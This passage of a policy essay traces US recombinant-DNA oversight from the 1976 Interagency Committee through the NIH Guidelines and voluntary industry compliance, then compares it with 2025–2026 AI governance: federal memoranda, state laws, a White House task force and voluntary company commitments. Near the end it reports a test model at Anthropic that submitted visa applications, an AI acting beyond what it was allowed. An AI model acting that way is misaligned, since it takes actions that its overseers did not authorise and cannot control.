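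Princeton, Berkeley, Amherst and several other towns made the NIH Guidelines mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland. Fredrickson had feared a patchwork of conflicting rules, but these governments mostly adopted them as their own, though Cambridge added a few restrictions.

Companies also had practical reasons to cooperate. The Guidelines limited certain experiments to ten liters, far less than a company would need to make a drug for sale, and only NIH could waive the limit. Several companies, including Genentech and Eli Lilly, submitted their plans to RAC. NIH approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin and interferon, and issued containment recommendations for such work in April 1980. Companies were not legally required to get approval, but having it gave them a respected answer to anyone who questioned their safety.

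By 1983, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees with NIH. Nobody seems to have known how many companies were doing rDNA work, so we cannot calculate a compliance rate from this number. Registration also did not prove that a company's laboratories followed the rules, because NIH had no power to inspect them.

### The committee's later work and the Coordinated Framework

In March 1977 Fredrickson told the Academy forum that the Interagency Committee would "probably self-destruct" once it had carried out its mandate, but it lasted longer than that suggests. It took up the international side of regulation, as well as patent policy, which had come up in June 1976 when Stanford and the University of California asked NIH how to handle patents on rDNA inventions. It also endorsed the voluntary section of the Guidelines before NIH adopted it in January 1980. Talbot wrote in 1983 that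 the committee had met "periodically" since 1976.

The date of the interagency committee's last meeting is unclear. The committee probably became less important after 1978, when RAC gave seats to the federal agencies concerned. By 1983, 15 agencies had seats and could discuss changes to the rules directly with the people who drafted them. In 1984 the staff of a House subcommittee recommended an interagency panel to improve cooperation on biotechnology, which suggests that the 1976 committee was no longer doing that job.

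By 1986 companies wanted to sell products and release modified organisms outdoors. That year the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the field among agencies under existing statutes. The FDA would regulate foods and drugs, the Department of Agriculture would regulate plants and animals, and the EPA would regulate pesticides and certain microbes used in the environment.

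This was close to the approach that the committee had rejected in 1977, but the government's aim had changed. The committee had looked for authority over every laboratory experiment, including those with no product and no known hazard. Drugs and pesticides were already regulated, whether or not their makers had used rDNA. The 1986 decision therefore does not show that the committee's lawyers had misread the law.

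### Results

The best-known violator was an NIH grantee, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 he used rDNA techniques without authorization to try to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, for thalassemia, an inherited blood disease. Fredrickson appointed a group of NIH employees to investigate, and they found that Cline had broken both the Guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. NIH penalized his existing grants and restricted his ability to win new ones for three years. The case shows that NIH could punish an American scientist even for work done abroad, provided that he depended on its money, but it had no comparable penalty for a company.

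LeRoy Walters, a Georgetown University ethicist who served three terms on RAC, estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and RAC together delayed rDNA research by two or three years at most. He considered the caution at least partly justified by what scientists knew at the time. He thought the main problem between 1976 and 1978 may have been the lack of a clear process for revising the Guidelines, more than their initial strictness. Without such a process, a proposal to change the rules could look like an attempt to break them. He added that Califano's activism and Congress's apparent readiness to create a new agency may have slowed the revision further.

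Walters thought the arrangement had worked reasonably well, partly because most research funding was federal, which gave researchers a strong incentive to comply, and partly because RAC worked in public. He had helped to run the system and admired Fredrickson, so he was not a detached judge. The system was also never seriously tested. Talbot reported in 1983 that millions of rDNA clones had produced no demonstrated hazard, but if the organisms were harmless to begin with, the absence of accidents is weak evidence that the rules prevented any.

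The Interagency Committee was only partly responsible for these results. It got the government's research agencies to commit jointly and publicly to the Guidelines, although at least three had adopted them before it asked. Its proposals went almost directly into the administration's bill, which would probably have been different without them. But Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger had already introduced bills in February 1977, and Kennedy was preparing to act, so Congress would have debated the subject anyway.

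The committee had less to do with the voluntary system that took the place of a statute. RAC, NIH and Califano's staff rewrote the Guidelines and opened them to companies, and the committee's recorded part was to endorse the voluntary section. It may have helped indirectly, since companies that expected a federal law had a reason to show that they could manage without one, but there is no direct evidence that this is why they cooperated. New evidence about risk was the main reason the rules were later relaxed. Other industrialized countries had much the same evidence, and Walters noted that they loosened their rules at about the same time.

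## Which parts of the model fit AI

Writers looking for precedents for AI governance often turn to gene splicing, but they usually write about the 1975 Asilomar conference. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) goes from Asilomar to later disputes over gene editing without mentioning the Interagency Committee. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a much more critical history, also leaves it out. Any lesson from the committee for AI must therefore be inferred from the committee's own record rather than from this literature.

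### Supporters and critics of the precedent

Supporters point out that the rules did not stop the science. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes that oversight and innovation can be compatible. LeRoy Walters's estimate of a modest delay to rDNA research is consistent with this view.

Vermeer, writing for the research organization RAND, is more cautious. The study compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and suggests the genetic engineering model for AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, because governments might not be able to control the hardware. Vermeer attributes the success of the 1974 moratorium to a small community of researchers who shared norms and broadly agreed about the risks. There is no such agreement about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit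 concerned with AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Vermeer notes that even many signatories ignored it.

Vermeer also lists private leadership as a feature genetic engineering and AI share. But rDNA research was not privately led in 1977, when Fredrickson put the federal share at 90 percent or more. Vermeer concentrates on norms and overlooks the power to withdraw grants, which was a major means of enforcement.

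Blue and Hogan argue that Asilomar is a bad model for a democracy because it lets the people who develop a technology decide which questions matter, usually technical ones about safety, and leaves the public to accept the answers. They mainly criticize a 2017 meeting at the same conference center, where the Future of Life Institute's invited guests produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. They also point to a reunion in 2000, where the participants, including many of the original organizers, agreed that the 1975 format no longer worked. Opinion had become too polarized, and scientists now had commercial interests that undermined their claim to govern themselves.

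This criticism applies to the drafting of the Guidelines, and the environmental groups made a similar one in 1976. It applies less to the Interagency Committee, whose members were government officials and whose proposals went to Congress for public debate.

In 2015, the lawyer Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a design closer to the committee's. Each emerging technology would have a "governance coordinating committee" to look for gaps and overlaps among the bodies working on it, without taking over their powers. They argued that technology moves faster than legislation, so governments will have to rely on soft law, and somebody needs to coordinate it. Unlike the 1976 committee, theirs would have included companies and public groups.

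### A common text for federal agencies

In November 1976 the research agencies all endorsed the same document. The nearest equivalent for AI is two memoranda the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. M-25-21 requires agencies to appoint chief AI officers, who meet in a council, and to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that strongly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and stop using it if it does not comply. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI.

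This is a stronger way to get many agencies to follow one text than the committee's method, because the budget office can instruct agencies, whereas Fredrickson had to ask them. But the memoranda are about the government's use of AI, so an agency that follows M-25-21 is usually controlling how its staff use a model that a company has already built. An agency that endorsed the Guidelines was controlling the experiments in which its scientists made new organisms.

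The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes standards that cover development too. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with companies on testing. NIST can write standards but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them, which is close to the division of labor Fredrickson wanted for NIH. The framework is much less specific than the NIH Guidelines, which prohibited some experiments and assigned the others a containment level. NIST's framework describes how an organization should identify and manage risks, but lets the organization decide how much risk to accept.

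The government also has separate rules for national security systems, which M-25-21 exempts. According to Executive Gov, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 directs agencies with national security functions to update their AI policies under a new framework and review them every year. The 1976 committee did not settle the question of security exemptions, and the original Guidelines had no equivalent annual review.

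### Money as the means of enforcement

The comparison fits worst on funding. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, and that private investment in American AI that year was $109 billion. A share of models is not a share of research money, so the first figure is not directly comparable to Fredrickson's estimate, but it leaves little doubt that companies pay for the most advanced systems. Grant conditions could still govern AI research at universities, but few universities can afford to train the largest models.

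The government has some influence as a customer. M-25-22 calls for contract terms on matters such as the use of government data and dependence on a single supplier, and agencies could in principle add safety conditions. These would be weaker than NIH's conditions because a company that loses a federal contract can still sell to other customers.

Federal buyers are also under pressure to adopt AI quickly. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that NSPM-11 gives national security agencies 120 days to change their procurement processes so they can rapidly bring in models from several vendors. Its headline also says that no vendor should be able to "pull the plug." NIH never had to worry that a grantee might cut it off. Having several suppliers would help, since an agency can more easily drop one company if others are ready to replace it.

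### The question of existing law

The closest counterpart to the Interagency Committee is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on October 4, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The task force is supposed to coordinate the federal effort on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027.

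Its leadership is very different from the 1976 committee's. Fredrickson ran a research agency, and the intelligence agencies had no members on his committee. Clayton is the director of national intelligence, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Of their agencies, only the FTC is a regulatory agency in the sense the 1976 committee used.

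The task force also started with a broader question. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability." At its first meeting, it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. None of these assignments is a review of existing statutes like the one the Interagency Committee's lawyers carried out.

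The leaders have nevertheless suggested that existing powers may be enough. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing (Reuters, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026). Kupor told Curi that AI regulation might end up divided among agencies, though it was too early to know (*Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026).

The committee's test would be useful for AI. Suppose a company uses its own money to train a powerful model, keeps it for internal research, and makes no public statements about it. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it might find neither here. The Justice Department can act only if a law has been broken. Contract conditions do not apply because the government has not bought the model. The committee thought that laboratories outside every federal authority justified a new statute in 1977, even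 though they were rare, and privately funded development is the normal case in AI.

Dividing the work among agencies, as in the Coordinated Framework of 1986, could work well for an AI product with an obvious regulator, such as a medical device. It would not help much with a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what to sell it for. Regulators would have to determine which agencies have authority over training, and at what point. The 1976 lawyers spent three meetings on this sort of question.

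### A new statute

The task force had not yet proposed a law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton wants to prevent overregulation, and Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it.

Fredrickson had the same worry, and the committee's proposal partly addressed it with revisable standards and a five-year expiry date. Neither guarantees that rules will change quickly, as NIH's slow first revision of the Guidelines showed.

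The AI company Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The draft at least partly agrees with the committee on preemption, since it would override some state laws, but Anthropic has since said it will rewrite that passage. The two proposals differ more on how the government would intervene. The committee's plan required a facility to have a license to operate, while Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That requirement would bring back the problem the committee saw in the workplace and chemical laws, which made regulators show a hazard before acting. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

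States have gone ahead in the meantime, as Cambridge did in 1976:

| State | Main requirements for large AI developers |
|---|---|
| California (SB 53, in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027) | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
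| Illinois (SB 315, from the start of 2027) | Annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 |

Some requirements in California and New York law also appear in the Interim Report, which recommended registration and protection for employees who reported violations. But New York registers developers, while the committee wanted each project registered. Neither state has an equivalent of the facility license that the report recommended.

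The conflict between state AI laws is so far milder than the "Balkanization" Fredrickson feared, because a company can satisfy every state by following the strictest rule on each point. In the 1970s, local rules stayed similar mainly because towns and states could copy the Guidelines. For AI, they have no comparably detailed federal text to copy, so their laws could diverge further if Congress does nothing.

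### Voluntary compliance by companies

Current AI policy most resembles the part of the rDNA system that developed after the statute failed. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. In early December the six signatories agreed on dates, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists from a White House statement. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

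The table sets the four requirements the committee wanted against the federal measures for AI in December 2026.

| Committee's requirement | Nearest federal measure for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Review inside the institution before research starts | Internal safety teams and board committees | None of the dated commitments requires a review before training |
| Common containment standards and prohibitions | Minimum internal standards | Each company has its own |
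| A national registry of projects | Model reviews at the Commerce Department; incident reports | The reviews are voluntary, and incident reports come after something has gone wrong |
| Monitoring, inspection and sanctions | External auditors | The company hires the auditor, and the commitments are voluntary |

The lack of a common standard matters most. When NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily in 1980, its detailed rules had already governed university laboratories for more than three years. A company's biosafety committee had to meet the same requirements as a university's. The AI companies have agreed to have standards but have not yet agreed on what those standards should contain, so two companies could both keep the promise and take very different precautions. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

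The Commerce Department's model reviews are a better match. Curi reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put top models through them. Genentech and Eli Lilly similarly submitted their production plans to RAC, although the law did not require it. However, RAC discussed proposed changes to its rules in public and could use established containment levels when it advised a company.

Trump has called the Accord "morally binding." Kupor and other officials argue that outside audits and reports to corporate boards have serious consequences under securities law. Directors who receive a damaging audit cannot easily tell investors that all is well. NIH had nothing like this in 1980, and it could be a real incentive for companies with public shareholders. But securities law protects investors from being misled, so a company could describe its risks accurately and still take them.

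Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the framework into binding regulation. If companies take that prospect seriously, it may encourage them to comply, as the threat of a federal law may have done in the late 1970s.

### Secrecy, speed and the direction of the evidence

Secrecy was a manageable problem for the committee because most rDNA scientists worked at universities and wanted to publish. Its plan for companies was to have them disclose information confidentially to the regulator. This could also work for AI, and outside auditors already depend on a similar arrangement. But an AI regulator would need it for almost all of the important work, whereas HEW would have needed it only for the small share done by companies.

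An AI model is also harder to contain than a bacterium. Vermeer stresses that genetic engineering nearly always involves physical things, such as cell cultures, while the products of AI development are digital. *E. coli* K-12 was unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, but a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original on suitable hardware. Secure computing facilities are roughly comparable to P3 and P4 laboratories, but biological containment has no obvious equivalent in AI.

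AI also changes faster than the Guidelines had to. In 2024 Vermeer wrote that scenarios of catastrophic risk from AI lacked the detail and rigor of those for nuclear weapons. By October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force had its first case, a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies against "delayed notification" of such incidents, and Michael began work on a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The procedure NIH adopted in 1979, with amendments about every three months, is a more realistic model for AI than the original Guidelines, though even three months may be slow.

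That procedure mostly loosened the rules, with the support of the scientists they covered, because the feared hazards did not appear. AI regulators cannot count on the same pattern, because they already have incidents to investigate. If the evidence continues to point toward greater danger, they will have to tighten rules against the companies' interests. The rDNA system never had to do this on a large scale, so its record is little evidence of how well voluntary compliance would hold up.
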